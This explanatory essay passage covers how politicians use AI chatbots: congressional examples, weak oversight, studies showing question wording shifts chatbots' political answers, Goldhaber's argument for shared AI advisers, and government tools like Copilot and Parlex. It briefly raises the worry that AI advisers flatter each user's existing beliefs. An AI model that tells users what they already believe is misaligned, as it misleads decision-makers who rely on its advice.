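Donald Trump has said he uses AI but declined to say how, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*. Members of Congress have been more open. The examples below come from The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), Larreal's *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (2026), and NOTUS's *Lawmakers Find a New Legislative Assistant*.

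| Member | Request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tommy Tuberville | Questions about public health insurance, during long drives | Information |
| Mike Flood | Where private equity firms were buying family homes | Information for a housing bill |
| Angus King | Wind and solar capacity, during a hearing | Information for a challenge he was about to make |
| Mark Alford | Background for a hearing, with sources | Information |
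| Aaron Bean | Statistics for speeches | Information, often to support a point |

King finds Claude very useful for data but is careful with its analysis. Tuberville admits he doesn't know whether ChatGPT's answers are entirely correct, but thinks they put him on the right path. Staff go further than most members. One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing, which gives the chatbot's output some influence over whom Congress hears.

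Critics' main complaint is weak oversight. The House forbids staff to enter constituents' personal details into chatbots or to let chatbots finalise legislation, but The Washington Post found nobody who knew of anyone being disciplined. An aide to Anna Paulina Luna pasted a summary into the public record with the words "Claude responded" still attached. Luna replied that most staff use AI and that nothing about it was illegal.

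All these reports show that politicians use chatbots, but not that a chatbot's answer changed a decision. Flood's housing bill passed, but nobody has identified a clause that would have been different without the chatbot. Decker tried to measure the effect in *Who Uses AI in Congress?* and found wide adoption but no change in the bills that members proposed. That is some evidence against a large influence, although a study of bills would miss an answer that changed a vote or a question at a hearing.

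### Private queries and official advice

When a minister asks officials why small firms are slow to adopt AI, several people see the question, and one of them may point out that the firms are not slow or that the figures are two years old. Other departments can object to the draft answer, and a named official has to explain any mistake. A minister who asks a chatbot the same question gets an answer in seconds, but no colleague has checked the premise and no department is responsible for it.

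*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) describes the politician as a principal and the chatbot as an agent, economists' terms for someone who delegates work and someone who does it. The politician can't see how the chatbot reached its answer or what biases its training left, and has to choose among competing models without knowing which is best. Much of this is also true of human advisers, but a minister can question them, compare them with rivals and dismiss them.

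Privacy also has advantages. A minister can ask what "quantum" means without looking foolish, and can explore an unpopular idea without a leak like the one that narrowed Obama's choices. Official advice can also be slanted, as it was when the generals presented one option as three. Private queries are most useful for finding questions to put to officials. The danger is greatest when a minister uses the answer in a speech or decision without checking it. Showing an official both the question and the answer removes much of that danger.

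### How wording and repetition change the answer

Na's accusation that the question was biased is plausible in general, because wording does affect chatbots' political answers. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They asked each question in two versions, using different loaded terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and scored the answers on a five-point scale from one side of the debate to the other.

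Answers moved an average of 0.74 points towards the side whose vocabulary the question used. Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models that anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The assumptions in a question had a larger effect than its vocabulary. A question about immigration might mention pressure on public services in one version and economic growth in the other. Such pairs produced answers 1.14 points apart on average, although some of that gap may come from models responding to the argument in the question. Describing the user as liberal instead of conservative moved the answers of two closed models by 0.61 and 0.68 points. Kyle began his podcast query by stating his office, and a chatbot could infer his party from that, but the experiment did not test job titles.

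The Gemini model in this test reversed its position in at most 0.9% of multiple-choice pairs when only the terms changed. Lee may have used a different version, but he and his opponents more likely got such different answers because they asked about different things than because of loaded vocabulary alone.

Repeating a question changes a chatbot's answer less. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot set-ups to judge 40 actions by recent American presidents, twice a day for 30 days. When given the same prompt twice in a row, the Claude models switched between calling an action good and bad for the country less than 1% of the time, and Gemini almost 4% of the time.

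However, the system a chatbot runs on can change while its name stays the same. On 27 September, Vasilyev's account at Mistral, the French company that makes one of the chatbots Kristersson used, moved to a new system. Its judgements became milder, and its average confidence in them fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. The main visible sign was a renamed option. A leader who asked about a policy before and after that date could easily have mistaken the change for new evidence.

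A politician can easily test a chatbot's answer by asking the question again in an opponent's words. If the answer changes, the first one mostly reflected how the question was worded. In a public dispute, publishing the question would let others run the same test.

### Goldhaber's case for shared advisers

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber argues that AI advisers could help rival governments avoid catastrophic mistakes if people trust them, if their methods for finding the truth deserve that trust, and if different advisers share enough of those methods to trust one another's reasoning. Each government would then understand the situation and know that its rivals understood it too. He is thinking mainly of a race to build AI that improves itself, in which governments have reason to sabotage each other's systems.

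Suppose two governments must each decide whether to sabotage the other. If both hold back, each gains 10. A government that sabotages gains 6 if its rival holds back and 3 if its rival also sabotages. A government that holds back while its rival sabotages gains nothing. Holding back is better only if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above 3/7, or about 43%. A government that puts the chance at 40% will sabotage, although both governments would prefer mutual restraint. If trusted advisers convince both governments that the chance is 60%, both hold back.

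This works because the governments' problem is mistrust. If sabotaging a restrained rival gained 12 instead of 6, each government would do better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other held back, and better information would not stop them. Goldhaber hopes advisers would also suggest hardware and institutions for verifying an agreement. Verification could help even with the higher gain from sabotage, because a government that expects to be caught gains less from cheating.

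Goldhaber lists serious objections. AI advisers may flatter each user's existing beliefs, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the advice is wise, and AI companies have an incentive to play down the risks of their own products. Trustworthy advisers may also take longer to build than more capable ones. The Korean dispute gives some reason to worry about the first objection, since both sides consulted Gemini and came away with support for their own position. Using the same chatbot does little to settle a dispute when the two sides have not agreed on what to ask it.

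### Official tools

Governments also provide AI tools, mostly for the staff who advise ministers. Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, to 1,000 staff from October to December 2024 and published an evaluation in August 2025. Most users saved a little time, especially on written work, but making images and scheduling took longer. According to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025), the evaluation found no evidence of higher productivity. It did not measure whether ministers received better advice.

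A tool called Parlex comes closer to advising on a decision. *Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis* describes how it searches years of parliamentary debates to suggest how members might react to a new policy. A minister would otherwise get this information from party managers, who have their own views about the policy. The government piloted Parlex and similar tools in five teams in November 2025. Parlex's forecasts should be unusually easy to evaluate, because Parliament publishes a transcript of what members go on to say.
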